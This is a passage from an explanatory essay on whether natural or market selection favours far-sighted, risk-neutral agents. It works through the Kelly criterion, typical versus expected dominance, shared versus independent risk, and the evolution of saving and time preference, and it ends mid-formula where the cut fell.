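# Whether selection favours far-sighted, resource-maximising agents over risk-averse ones

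## What does it mean for one kind of agent to dominate a population?

Evolutionary biologists and economists both study how competition changes which preferences are common. Both consider a population of agents (animals, households, investors or firms) that hold resources such as food, land or money, and whose choices affect how fast those resources multiply. Agents with different preferences choose differently, so their resources grow at different rates, and in time agents with one kind of preference may hold almost all the resources.

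Much of this research concerns two traits, foresight and attitude to risk. Foresight is how much an agent cares about distant outcomes and plans for them. Attitude to risk is whether it takes any gamble with a higher average return or accepts a lower average for safety. Whether far-sighted agents that maximise their average resources will crowd out the rest depends first on what "crowd out" means, because a group can be the largest on average across all possible outcomes and still be tiny in nearly every case.

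### Lineages and their shares

The thing that grows or shrinks is a lineage: an agent together with the copies, descendants or holdings that carry on its preferences. A family of birds with an inherited taste for risk is a lineage, and so is a fund that reinvests its profits under an unchanging policy. If a lineage starts with resources G₀ and multiplies them by Q₁ in the first period, Q₂ in the next and so on, then after T periods it holds

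G_T = G₀ × Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Q_T.

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn builds on this equation in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (2003), where Q is the number of surviving offspring per parent, which he takes to be proportional to the parent's resources. Without chance, if one lineage's growth factor is always smaller than the other's by at least some fixed proportion, its size relative to the other goes to zero, whatever their starting sizes. For example, if one lineage starts a hundred times as large as another but multiplies by 1.1 each period while the other multiplies by 1.2, the smaller lineage catches up after 53 periods.

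What matters here is the ratio between lineages. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, write one investor's share of the total wealth of two as

share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − λ)/λ) × R),

where λ is her share at the start and R is the factor by which the other investor's wealth has grown divided by the factor by which hers has. They point out that this share corresponds to the frequency of a gene variant in population genetics. A high share does not mean that a lineage is thriving. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* (2025) includes a model with a steady habitat in which numbers fall by 2% every generation. A lineage confined to that habitat would still come to dominate a rival that fell by 3%, and both would die out.

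### Objectives, behaviour and final values

An agent's objective is whatever ranks outcomes and so guides its choices. Economists write it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The agent's behaviour is the choices it actually makes. Its final value is what it wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. While they are saving, a miser and the future founder of a hospital may make exactly the same investments, although only the miser wants money for its own sake.

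An objective affects a lineage's share of the population only through the choices it produces, so two lineages with different objectives but identical choices grow at the same rate. Evolved preferences therefore need not be preferences for reproduction. Sinn calls them "surrogate" preferences. People eat because they are hungry and rest because they are tired, and they need not think about the effect on their descendants.

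An agent that cares directly about offspring can lose to one that doesn't. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these odds. One type of agent cares about offspring, so it tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and flips a coin if they tie. A single trial yields too few offspring to be a good guide, and this agent commits to B a third of the time. Another type simply likes A. It averages 5/3 offspring, while the type that experiments averages 14/9 after its trial, so the type that likes A takes over the population.

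Robson's earlier *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) compares such tastes to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to pieces and positions. The program could not calculate to the end of the game, so it used scores that reflected how much each piece had contributed to winning in many past games. Robson treats nature as an employer and the individual as an employee who knows local conditions better. Nature's experience is built into what the employee wants, and the employee works out how to get it. The argument explains why selection may leave agents with final values other than reproduction, but it is of limited use for predicting those values, because it allows any that lead to good enough choices.

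### Attitudes to risk

Suppose each agent must choose in every period between two ways of using all its resources. The safe option multiplies them by 1.2. The risky option multiplies them by 2 or by 0.6, with equal chance. Neither option can reduce an agent's resources to zero. The risky option's average factor is (2 + 0.6)/2 = 1.3, which is higher than 1.2, but its geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 0.6, or about 1.095, which is lower.

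An agent is risk-neutral if it ranks gambles by their average alone, which happens when its utility u is linear in its resources w. It is risk-averse if it always finds a sure amount at least as good as a gamble with that average. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* (2015) expresses risk aversion as a concave utility curve, meaning that each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. An agent's attitude to risk can be measured by its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it would accept in exchange for a gamble. An agent that now holds one unit would value the risky option as follows.

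| Objective | Utility function | Certainty equivalent of the risky option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (linear) | u(w) = w | 1.30 | risky |
| Logarithmic | u(w) = ln w | 1.10 | safe |
| Constant relative risk aversion, γ = 2 | u(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ) | 0.92 | safe |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, α = 0.1 | u(w) = −e^(−αw) | 1.28 | risky |

Under log utility, every doubling of resources adds the same utility, whether from one unit to two or from a million to two million. The constant relative risk aversion family includes both of the simpler objectives. Utility is linear at γ = 0, and choices approach those of log utility as γ approaches 1. Agents in this family evaluate proportional changes in their resources, so they make the same choice between the two options whether they hold one unit or a billion. Those with γ above about 0.49 choose the safe option.

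Economists measure the curvature of a utility function by the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u″/u′. For an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, this coefficient is α at every level of resources, so the agent evaluates a gamble over ten units the same way whether it is rich or poor. But the stakes in the running bet grow with the agent's holdings, so the agent in the table takes the risky option only until it holds about four units, and the safe one from then on.

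The table also shows that agents with different objectives can make the same choices. Agents with log utility and agents with γ = 2 both always choose the safe option, so the ratio of their shares never changes. If they could divide their resources between the two options, the log agent would put a quarter at risk and the more cautious γ = 2 agent about an eighth, and their growth rates would differ.

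### Typical and expected dominance

Now let two lineages start with one unit each. One always plays safe and the other always takes the risky option. Assume too that the risk is shared, so that a single coin toss each period settles the outcome for every member of the risky lineage. (A drought that hits a whole species is a shared risk.)

After 20 periods the safe lineage holds 38 units. The risky lineage holds 190 on average, five times as much, but its median holding, with ten good periods and ten bad ones, is only 6. It needs at least twelve good periods to finish ahead of the safe lineage, which happens about 25% of the time. Histories with fifteen or more good periods make up about 2% of the possibilities but account for more than two thirds of the average.

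The gap between the two measures grows with time. After 200 periods, the risky lineage's average holding is about nine million times that of the safe lineage, but its chance of being ahead has fallen to about 1.4%. In the median history, the safe lineage is more than eighty million times larger than the risky one.

A lineage can dominate in two ways. It has typical dominance if the probability that it holds nearly all the resources approaches one over time. It has expected dominance if it holds most of the resources on average over all possible histories, even if the histories in which it holds most of them are rare. In the running bet, safe play has typical dominance and risky play has expected dominance.

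The second definition averages amounts of resources across all histories, weighted by probability. By that measure, the risky lineage has 83% of the two lineages' combined resources after 20 periods. If its share is instead calculated within each history and then averaged, it has 29%. The first figure is higher because, unlike the average share, it gives more weight to histories with more total resources, and in a few histories the total is enormous. Arguments that rest on expected amounts can therefore mislead anyone who cares about the fraction of a fixed stock, such as all the land on an island.

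Sinn thinks typical dominance is the kind that describes natural selection. He first shows that a lineage which always maximises its expected growth factor eventually has a far larger expected size than its rival. He then dismisses the result as having "little meaning for natural selection", since a lineage's relative size can shrink towards zero even while its relative expected size explodes. This seems right as a prediction of what an observer would find, because an observer sees only one history. Typical dominance depends on the long-run growth rate, which is the average of the logarithm of the factor by which resources multiply each period. This rate is 0.182 for safe play and 0.091 for risky play. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) states the general rule that the type with the highest long-run growth rate gains share until almost all agents belong to it. The policy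 that maximises the expected logarithm each period, and therefore this rate, is called the growth-optimal or Kelly rule.

The rule concerns the long run, and a quarter of the time twenty periods are not long enough. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a study of investing by the log rule, finds that the wait can be very long when the risks are large, as in many business ventures, and moderate when they are small. An agent that loses the contest also need not have made a mistake. The economist Paul Samuelson conceded that, with a probability that approaches one over time, someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will beat someone with other tastes for risk, but he did not think this was a reason to change one's tastes (*Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson 2011). A risk-neutral agent that takes the risky option 200 times in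 a row will probably be outgrown, even though it gets exactly the gamble it prefers.

The other side in that dispute favours a different example, which Peters and Adamou (2018) discuss in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*. A coin toss either raises a gambler's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Average wealth across an infinite number of gamblers, each with a separate coin, rises by 5% a round. But a single gambler has no access to the others' winnings, and almost every gambler who keeps playing loses about 5% a round.

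A large lineage sometimes has such access. If each member of the risky lineage tosses its own coin, the risks are independent. About half the members double their resources each period and the rest keep 60%, so the lineage's total resources multiply by very nearly 1.3. After 20 periods it holds close to 190 units in practically every history. The risky lineage then has both typical and expected dominance.

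So the same lineage does best by being cautious about shared risks and neutral about independent ones, which raises the question of what objective to ascribe to the winners. In his blog post *Evolved Desires*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that selection favours logarithmic preferences over a lineage's success. Wei Dai replied in the comments that a utility function is hardly a utility function if it switches between linear and logarithmic depending on how correlated the risks are, and that it makes more sense to speak of selection for behavioural strategies. Hanson answered that any risk can be split into a correlated and an uncorrelated part, and that an agent can have different preferences about each. Both descriptions predict the same choices, but Dai's is safer for inferring what the winners want for its own sake, because it is a weaker claim.

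### Two meanings of myopia

Writers on these subjects use "myopic" in two senses. Lo and colleagues use it to describe what an investor cares about: she is myopic if she maximises her expected share of wealth after one period and gives no weight to anything later. The opposite trait is patience, which economists measure by a discount factor, the weight an agent puts on an outcome one period away relative to the same outcome now. An outcome twenty periods away counts for 12% as much as the same outcome now if the factor is 0.9, and 82% as much if it is 0.99.

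In investment theory, an investor with a myopic policy chooses as if the next period were the last. Even someone who cares only about the distant future may lose nothing by deciding this way. According to the Norwegian School of Economics profile *Jan Mossin*, the economist showed in 1968 that a myopic policy is optimal for investors with constant relative risk aversion when returns in different periods are independent. *The Myopic Property in Decision Models* proves that when returns are correlated over time, the policy remains optimal only for investors with log utility.

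In the running bet, an agent that wants the largest expected holding after twenty periods should take the risky option every time. A risk-neutral agent that cares only about the coming period should do the same, so an observer couldn't tell from their choices which one was looking ahead. With constant absolute risk aversion, the horizon does affect the choice. The agent in the table, which holds one unit, takes the risky option if it cares only about the coming period. If it cares instead about its holdings after twenty periods and plans to play safe in the last nineteen, it refuses the gamble, because each unit it holds after the first period will grow to about 32 and the stakes are correspondingly larger. The word "myopic" is clearest when kept for agents that care only about the present period, whatever method they use to decide.

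### The question in its parts

Agents can combine any degree of foresight with any attitude to risk, so the guess that far-sighted, risk-neutral agents will crowd out the rest combines separate claims about foresight and risk neutrality. The running bet cannot show whether foresight wins, because patience helps only where agents can give up resources now for more later, and the bet offers no such trade. Risk neutrality has both expected and typical dominance when agents bet on separate coins, but only expected dominance when they share a coin. Whether it wins therefore depends on which risks matter most and how long the contest lasts.

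Foresight itself may also change how agents treat risk. A far-sighted agent values today's resources for what they can bring later, so its attitude to today's gambles (its induced preference) depends on what it ultimately values and on its plans. Hanson holds that over many periods this pushes agents towards logarithmic risk aversion. In an objection quoted in the same post, Carl Shulman expects the winners to value resources almost in proportion to their amount.

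## When does selection favour caution among agents that look one step ahead?

A myopic agent considers only the present period's outcome when it chooses, but that outcome affects its lineage for much longer because growth compounds. Among such agents, selection favours the one-period attitude to risk that produces the most compound growth. In the running example, the safe option multiplies resources by 1.2, and the risky one multiplies them by 2 or 0.6 depending on a fair coin flip. The attitude selection favours here depends on which agents share the same flip.

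### Independent risks average out

When each of n members tosses its own coin, the lineage's total is the sum of n separate results. By the law of large numbers, a large lineage of risk-takers therefore grows by close to the average factor of 1.3 each period. If each member starts with one unit, that lineage holds close to n × 1.3^T units after T periods, against n × 1.2^T for one that always plays safe. The ratio between them doubles about every nine periods. Selection then favours agents that pick the option with the highest average, as a risk-neutral agent does.

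Three risk-takers are enough for the lineage to beat safe play if they pool their resources after each period and divide them equally. With this pooling, two risk-takers grow by a factor of 1.193 a period in the long run, three by 1.230 and ten by 1.280.

The averaging works only while the resources stay spread over many independent coin flips. Animals spread them automatically because they turn food into offspring, each with its own luck. But if a hundred investors each reinvest only their own winnings, a few lucky ones eventually hold most of the total, and its growth falls back towards the 1.095 that a single risk-taker can expect.

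An animal that is risk-neutral about offspring also need not be risk-neutral about food or money. Robson and Robalino assume that an animal with resources r has f(r) offspring on average. When risks are independent, selection favours animals that maximise the average of f(r), so f acts as their utility function. If offspring rise only with the square root of resources, an animal that starts with one unit averages 1.095 offspring from safe play in the running bet and 1.094 from risky play, so risk no longer has an advantage. Sinn assumes that offspring are proportional to resources, on the Malthusian ground that food limits how many young survive. But he concedes that a very large windfall may exceed what an animal can turn into young, which would give a rich animal a further reason for caution.

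### Shared risks compound

Now let one toss settle the outcome for the whole lineage. If k of the T tosses are good, one unit becomes 2^k × 0.6^(T−k). The average logarithm of the growth factor is then

(k/T) × ln 2 + (1 − k/T) × ln 0.6.

The fraction k/T approaches one half, so this average approaches 0.091, or a factor of 1.095 a period. The law of large numbers applies here too, but over periods instead of members, and because the growth factors of the periods multiply, their logarithms average out. A bad toss shrinks the base that every later toss multiplies. Sinn likewise points out that a mistake in one generation leaves the population permanently smaller than it would have been.

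An agent that divides its resources between the two options can do better than one that puts everything into either. If it puts a fraction f into the risky option, its resources multiply by 1.2 + 0.8f after a good toss and by 1.2 − 0.6f after a bad one. Under a shared coin, its long-run growth factor per toss is the square root of the product of these two.

| Fraction at risk | Good period | Bad period | Long-run factor, separate coins | Long-run factor, one shared coin |
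|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 25% | 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.225 | 1.212 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 0.90 | 1.250 | 1.200 |
| 75% | 1.80 | 0.75 | 1.275 | 1.162 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.300 | 1.095 |

More risk is always better with separate coins, but with a shared coin growth peaks when a lineage risks 25% of its resources, and risking half does no better than risking nothing. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) gives the general condition. Some risk is worth taking whenever the gamble's average exceeds the safe factor, but risking everything is best only if the gamble's harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) is at least as high as the safe factor. The harmonic mean of 2 and 0.6 is 0.92, so the safe option would have to shrink resources by 8% a period for risking everything to be best.

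So selection on shared risks favours what an agent with log utility would do, which is to take a favourable gamble at a limited size rather than avoid risk altogether. Biologists call this bet-hedging, where a lineage gives up some average growth to reduce how much its growth varies between generations. For modest gambles, the long-run growth factor is roughly the average factor minus the variance divided by twice the average. At 25% risk this gives 1.225 − 0.0125, or about 1.212.

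Maximising long-run growth can mean giving up much of the average gain. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* (Finkelstein and Whitley, 1981) describes two assets that depend on the same fair coin. The first gains 100 times the stake on heads and loses the stake on tails. The second loses ten times the stake on heads and gains an amount equal to the stake on tails. The second asset loses money on average, yet the growth-optimal policy puts 46% of the investor's capital into it because it gains when the first loses. This lowers the average gain per unit of capital to 24.7, from the 49.5 that the first asset alone would give.

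The advantage of the best policy can also take a long time to show. In the running bet, the lineage that risks 25% needs about 55 periods to have a 95% chance of being ahead of one that risks everything, and more than 500 to have the same chance against one that risks nothing. Over a few dozen generations, selection would thin out lineages that risk everything but would hardly distinguish those that risk 25% from those that risk nothing.

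Extinction is a special case because no growth in the good periods can make up for it in the long run. If a gamble carries a 1% chance per period of wiping out the whole lineage, the lineage has only a 13% chance of lasting 200 periods. Sinn concludes that survival takes strict priority over growth in evolution. Log utility gives survival the same priority, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If each member instead faces a separate 1% risk of death per period, a large lineage's growth factor falls by only about 1%.

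### What the theorems prove

The mathematics came from J. L. Kelly's 1956 analysis of a gambler who bets a fixed fraction γ of his capital on each toss of a biased coin. The gambler wins an amount equal to his stake with probability p and loses the stake with probability q = 1 − p. Whenever p is above one half, he maximises his average capital by betting all of it on every toss. With p = 0.6, the average then grows by 20% a toss, but the gambler has about one chance in 27,000 of having any money left after twenty tosses.

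Finkelstein and Whitley set out Kelly's alternative. After W wins and L losses in n tosses, the gambler's capital has multiplied by (1 + γ)^W × (1 − γ)^L. The logarithm of this, divided by n, approaches

p ln(1 + γ) + q ln(1 − γ),

because the fraction of wins approaches p and the fraction of losses approaches q. The expression is highest at γ = p − q, or 20% in this example, where capital grows by about 2% a toss. A gambler who sticks to any other fixed fraction has a lower growth rate and so, with probability one, eventually falls behind for good.

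That argument compares only growth rates, which is a crude test because two fortunes can have the same growth rate while the gap between them grows without limit, if the gap grows more slowly than exponentially. The statistician Leo Breiman therefore studied the ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly gambler's, and Finkelstein and Whitley extended his results to a wider class of gambles. They proved that the average of this ratio never exceeds one, whatever policy the rival follows, even one that reacts to past results. So a rival who starts with the same fortune as the Kelly gambler has at most a one in ten chance of being ten times as rich at any given date.

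They also found that for many rival policies the average ratio is exactly one. In the running bet, a lineage that always plays safe ends a period with either 1.2/1.4 or 1.2/1.05 times the resources of the lineage that risks 25%, and those two ratios average to one. So do the ratios for a lineage that risks everything. Yet with probability one, the resources of each of these rivals shrink towards zero relative to the Kelly lineage's. The average stays at one because a few histories in which the rival is enormously larger offset all the others. Because typical and expected dominance differ in this way, the Kelly result is most useful when stated as a claim about probabilities.

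Sinn extended the gambling result to a theorem about preferences. He assumes that extinction is impossible, all members of a lineage share the same luck in each generation, luck is independent across generations, and the number of offspring is proportional to resources. One lineage maximises the expected logarithm of its growth factor. The other makes choices whose expected logarithm is lower by at least some fixed amount, however small, in every generation. Over time, the probability approaches one that the ratio of the second lineage's size to the first's is below an exponentially shrinking bound.

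The proof adds up the differences between the two lineages' log growth factors. The expected sum grows in proportion to T, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of T, so for large T the sum is almost certainly positive. This requires the variance of the differences to stay bounded. Sinn states the bound for the growth factors, but the proof uses it for their logarithms, and the two are not equivalent when factors can come close to zero. The theorem holds if the bound applies to the logarithms instead.

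Sinn adds that risk neutrality may still come fairly close to the best attitude. This is true for small gambles but not for the running bet, where a risk-neutral agent, which risks everything, grows by a factor of 1.095 a period, compared with 1.212 under the best policy. His theorem also requires that log utility be among the preferences that have arisen. If every agent either always plays safe or always takes the whole gamble, selection favours those that play safe.

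Most real risks are partly shared and partly independent. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, models both kinds together. Selection favours the type with the most expected offspring when the environment is fixed, but when the environment varies at random it favours a type that is less averse to independent risk than to shared risk. The model calculates a type's long-run growth rate by averaging its members' growth factors within each shared condition, taking the logarithm of each average, and then averaging those logarithms over all conditions. Independent luck is averaged out within each condition, so the logarithm applies only to shared luck.

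Suppose good and bad seasons are equally likely in the running bet, and a risk-taker has a 75% chance of doubling in a good season and 25% in a bad one, with separate luck for each member within a season. A large lineage of risk-takers then multiplies by 1.65 in good seasons and 0.95 in bad ones, for a long-run factor of 1.252, which still beats safe play. Risk loses its advantage only when the chances of doubling are about 86% in good seasons and 14% in bad ones, where differences between seasons account for about half the variance of the gamble. A moderate correlation between members' outcomes is therefore not enough to make selection favour safe play over an all-or-nothing gamble.

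Under Robson's criterion, selection can favour choices that look foolish to an individual. For example, one gamble might yield 2 or 0.6, depending on a single coin toss shared by the whole lineage, while another yields 1.95 or 0.55, depending on a separate toss for each member. Each member's own prospects are better with the first gamble, because both outcomes are higher. But a large lineage that takes the second grows by a factor of 1.25 per period, compared with 1.095 for one that takes the first. An agent shaped by selection under such conditions therefore has to care how its luck is correlated with that of others.

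Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, suggested that this may explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse. Robson and Robalino describe an experiment that offers some support. Each subject stacked up to 50 boxes before a laser fired at a random height. She earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral subject would stack 25, and the average subject playing alone stacked 19.5. Subjects stacked slightly fewer when the same laser also decided the pay of 30 other people. The extra caution disappeared when the others tended to win whenever the subject lost. The effect was about as large as the difference in risk-taking between men and women. This result fits the theory, but a small shift in a laboratory game is weak evidence about how the preference arose.

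The contrast between the two kinds of risk also depends on how a model treats time. In the running bet, everyone reproduces at once at the end of each period. Robson and Robalino discuss a model by Robatto and Szentes in which births and deaths happen continuously, at rates that do not depend on age. If a population grows at one rate half the time and at another rate the other half, its long-run growth rate is the plain average of the two, so shared variation in the rates does not lower it. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* separates such variation from natural disasters, which cut the population all at once. A disaster that halves a population multiplies it by one half however finely a model divides time, so compounding still applies.

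Age also matters. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, identify conditions under which shared risk in fertility raises growth if it falls on the young and lowers it if it falls on the old. When fertility or mortality depends on age, shared risk usually does worse than independent risk.

### Why a myopic agent can keep up with a planner

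All these results concern the long run, so it may seem that only a far-sighted agent could follow the best policy. Log utility makes foresight unnecessary. After T periods, the logarithm of a lineage's resources is

ln G_T = ln G₀ + ln Q₁ + ln Q₂ + … + ln Q_T.

If a choice doesn't change later opportunities, it affects only its own period's term in the sum. Earlier luck is already fixed. An agent therefore maximises the expected sum over a thousand periods by maximising each term in turn. An agent with log utility that cares only about the coming period makes the same choices, risking 25% every time.

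Agents with other levels of constant relative risk aversion can also plan one period at a time when returns are independent, but their plans don't maximise long-run growth. The agent with γ = 2 risks about an eighth of its resources, and its lineage grows by a factor of about 1.209 a period instead of 1.212. In the typical history, it therefore takes about 270 periods to fall to half the size of a lineage with log utility. Only log utility makes the one-period choice the same as the growth-optimal choice for every gamble.

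The contest therefore selects for a way of betting, whether or not the agent plans ahead. A myopic agent with log utility, a planner with log utility over the distant future, and a planner that wants its lineage to outgrow every other with near certainty will all make the same bets. Finkelstein and Whitley note that Kelly expected economists to misread him on this point. His gambler maximises the expected logarithm of wealth because of how bets compound, and need not value money logarithmically.

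A simple psychology might be enough to produce such behaviour. Weber's law holds that people notice a change in a weight, light or sound when it exceeds a fixed fraction of the original level. Sinn (1985), in *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory*, argued that a myopic agent who perceives wealth in this way should have constant relative risk aversion, and that a planner who perceives wealth this way will also show it in his present decision. This argument does not determine the value of γ. Sinn later wrote that natural selection seems to favour the logarithmic case, and that he could not tell whether the match with the laws of perception was a coincidence or had a deeper cause.

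### Small groups with a fixed number of places

So far a lineage's size has been proportional to its success, without limit. But many contests have a fixed number of places, such as nesting sites, and a member's chance of filling each place with its offspring is its payoff divided by the group's total payoff. Success then brings diminishing returns, because a member that increases its payoff also increases the total.

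Suppose a group has two members, one of which plays safe and gets 1.2 units, while the other takes a risk and gets either 2 or 0.6 on a coin toss. The safe player's expected share of the next generation is 37.5% if the risk succeeds and 66.7% if it fails. This averages 52%, even though the risky option has the higher average payoff. With two members of each type and a separate coin toss for each risk-taker, the two types do almost exactly equally well. In a large group with equal numbers of each type, the risk-takers get 52%. Luck averages out less in a small group, so independent risks have some of the effect of shared ones.

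Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, simulated this effect with gambles that all had the same average payoff. Each agent inherited a number χ between 0 and 1. Once in its life it received a payoff of 1/χ with probability χ and nothing otherwise, and this payoff determined its reproductive success. An agent with χ = 1 was certain to receive 1, while one with χ = 0.1 had one chance in ten of receiving 10. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each for 950 generations with a mutation rate of 1%. In populations of 100, χ averaged 0.69, compared with the 0.5 expected if selection favoured neither caution nor risk, but selection favoured caution little or not at all in populations of 5,000 or 10,000.

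The biologist John Gillespie explained in the 1970s that, in a population of N, the effective success of a type is roughly its average payoff minus the variance of its payoff divided by N. For an agent with χ = 0.5 the variance is 1, so its disadvantage against a safe agent is about 1% in a population of 100 and 0.02% in one of 5,000. Mutation at a rate of 1% probably outweighs a disadvantage this small.

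Without mutation, and given unlimited time, caution's advantage can persist in large populations. For example, one type might take a gamble that pays 5 or 15 with equal chance, while the other takes a sure payoff of 10. If the two types start in equal numbers, Gillespie's approximation gives the cautious type about a 55% chance of taking over, whatever the population's size, because a larger population makes the riskier type's handicap smaller but prolongs the contest in the same proportion. The effect is slight, and a small advantage in average payoff would outweigh it in any large population.

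Hintze and colleagues also divided a population of 16,384 into 128 groups of 128 and let agents migrate between them. Caution evolved even when half of each group migrated every generation. It depended on the size of the group in which agents competed, presumably because a member with a huge payoff could win no more places than its own group had. Hintze and colleagues suggest that human caution may date from a long history of living in groups of about 150. Their model shows that this is possible, but it uses an unusually harsh gamble in which losers leave no offspring.

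Caution evolved in these simulations only when the gamble was rare and had a large effect on success. If an animal takes ten separate gambles whose payoffs add up over its life, the variance of its average payoff is a tenth of that for a single gamble, and the 55% in the earlier example falls to just over 50%. This kind of selection should therefore affect how animals choose mates or breeding sites more than how they search for food each day.

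### Competing for a larger share

An agent may also care directly about its share of total wealth. To study this case, Lo, Orr and a colleague extended Brennan and Lo's model of choice between two assets, using ideas from Orr's earlier work. An investor chooses the fraction f of her wealth to put into a risky asset so as to maximise her expected share of the combined wealth of herself and a rival, whose fraction g is fixed. Both hold the same assets, so the risk is shared, and the model assumes that their trades do not affect prices. In the main example, the risky asset doubles or halves the money invested in it with equal probability and the safe asset leaves it unchanged, so the Kelly rule puts half of the investor's wealth into the risky asset.

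If the rival follows the Kelly rule, the investor should too, over one period or many. If he doesn't, her best choice depends on her initial wealth. Suppose he puts everything into the risky asset and she looks one period ahead. Under the model's formula, she should take no risk if she starts with 20% of the total wealth. If she starts with half, she should put about 51% in the risky asset, close to the Kelly rule, and if she starts with 80%, about 70%. A rich investor protects her lead by investing more like her rival, because his good luck then can't change her share much. A poor investor has little share to lose and more to gain by doing well when he does badly. Lo and colleagues prove this pattern for rivals who stay close to the Kelly rule, and find some exceptions among rivals who depart further from it.

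Whatever her wealth, an investor competing for a share of total wealth should never deviate further from the Kelly rule than her rival does in the same direction. The rule is therefore a stable equilibrium for such investors, but the incentive to follow it can be weak. If an investor's share is tiny, each period multiplies it by roughly the ratio of her growth factor to her rival's. Against a rival who follows the Kelly rule, that ratio averages one whatever mix of the two assets she holds, so her expected share after one period is almost the same for every mix.

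As the number of periods grows without limit, any fraction with a higher long-run growth rate than the rival's brings the investor's share to 100%, so many different policies become equally good in the limit. But every finite horizon has a best reply to the rival, and in the main example this reply does not converge to the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth, as the horizon lengthens. An investor who wants the largest expected share by a distant date therefore has to choose her policy in response to her rival's, rather than simply grow as fast as possible.

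### Contests with few winners

In other contests, success depends on rank. Sometimes only the strongest males in a herd breed, or only the best-performing funds attract new money. Suppose that only the top tenth of a large population reproduces, in equal numbers, and that each risk-taker in the running bet tosses its own coin. Risk-takers who win have 2 units and so rank above every safe player. If risk-takers start as 1% of the population, winners make up 0.5% of it and fill 5% of the breeding places. Risk-takers fill 25% of the places in the next generation and all of them in the generation after that.

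The size of the losses makes no difference. If the bad outcome were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the risky option's average would fall to 1.05, below the safe 1.2, and risk-takers would take over just as fast. Agents that finish in the middle or last get nothing, so they lose nothing by gambling and may finish above the cutoff. This kind of contest favours agents that seek risk for its own sake, which a risk-neutral agent does not do.

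Once the prize is large enough to beat the safe payoff, the spread of risk-taking depends on how often the gamble succeeds, and a larger prize makes no difference. While risk-takers are rare, their share of the population is multiplied each generation by the chance of winning divided by the fraction of the population that reproduces. With a 50% chance of winning, risk-taking spreads if fewer than half reproduce and declines if more than half do. When three quarters reproduce, the contest mainly removes the worst performers, and the share of risk-takers falls by a third each generation. If the gamble succeeds only one time in twenty, risk-taking declines even when only the top tenth reproduces.

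To win such a contest, risk-takers must also each toss their own coin. If they all share one toss, a bad result puts them all below every safe player. The first bad toss then eliminates the risk-takers, provided there are enough safe players to fill the breeding places, which here takes only a tenth of the population.

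## Are agents that care about the distant future favoured?

Foresight gave no advantage in the running bet because an agent could not give up anything now to have more later. Agents that can save do have this choice. Suppose two savers start with equal wealth and earn the same return. One saves 99% of her wealth each period and spends the rest, while the other saves 95%. The return multiplies both fortunes by the same factor, so it cancels out of their ratio, which after 100 periods is

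(0.99 / 0.95)^100 ≈ 62.

The first saver then has 98% of their combined wealth. Her wealth grows by only about 4% relative to the other saver's each period, but this growth compounds. If she earns 5% a period, the other saver has to earn about 9.4% to keep up.

Differences in patience can produce these saving rates. Consider an agent that gets log utility from what it spends each period and discounts later periods by a factor β. Spending now has a weight of 1, and all later spending has a combined weight of β + β² + β³ + …, which equals β/(1 − β). With log utility, the agent divides its wealth in proportion to these weights, so it saves a fraction β whatever the return. The two savers therefore behave like agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95. A fully myopic agent, with a discount factor of zero, spends everything in the first period and leaves its lineage with nothing. Discount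 factors have a similar effect in some market models.

Agents that save more do better in the contest, whatever their motive. The anthropologist Rogers (1994) points out in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* that every animal that builds a nest or burrow puts off consumption for a later reward, and few of these animals can be thinking decades ahead. The example also treats everything an agent spends as lost to its lineage, so an agent that saved everything would do best. But animals have to eat to survive, and their lineages grow only if they spend resources on offspring. Evolutionary models are therefore about when an animal should spend its resources, and on whom.

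### Saving for descendants

*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models how much each generation would evolve to save for the next when the environment limits the total population. In equilibrium, agents act as if they were maximising the sum of utility per head over the present and all future generations, without discounting later ones. They therefore follow the golden rule of saving, which is the saving rate that gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations (Collins, 2013, *Natural selection and saving*).

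For example, suppose each generation inherits k units of capital, produces 4√k units of output, and leaves part of it as capital for the next generation, which is the same size. If every generation leaves 4 units, each produces 8 and consumes 4, which is the most that all of them can consume indefinitely. A lineage that gives the next generation half as much weight as the present one settles at 1 unit of capital, so each generation produces 4 and consumes 3. A generation that runs the capital down from 4 units to 1 can consume 7, but all its successors have less to live on. If consumption determines how many children survive, the lineage that saves more will eventually be larger.

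Population growth introduces some discounting. Because the sum counts utility per head, each descendant has less weight when there are more of them. If the population doubles every generation, one person in the next generation counts half as much as one person today. Collins reports that Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to estimate a discount rate between zero and a few per cent a year. He adds that developed Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires, so the model poorly describes how their people behave now.

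### Why sexual reproduction adds a discount

Rogers arrived at a higher rate by allowing for sexual reproduction. Consider a rare gene that makes a mother give up a benefit so that her daughter will receive a larger one on reaching the mother's present age. At the same age, the two women can expect the same number of future children, so a unit of benefit is worth as much to one as to the other. But the daughter has only a one in two chance of inheriting the gene. The gene therefore spreads only if

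½ × e^(−ρT) × B > C,

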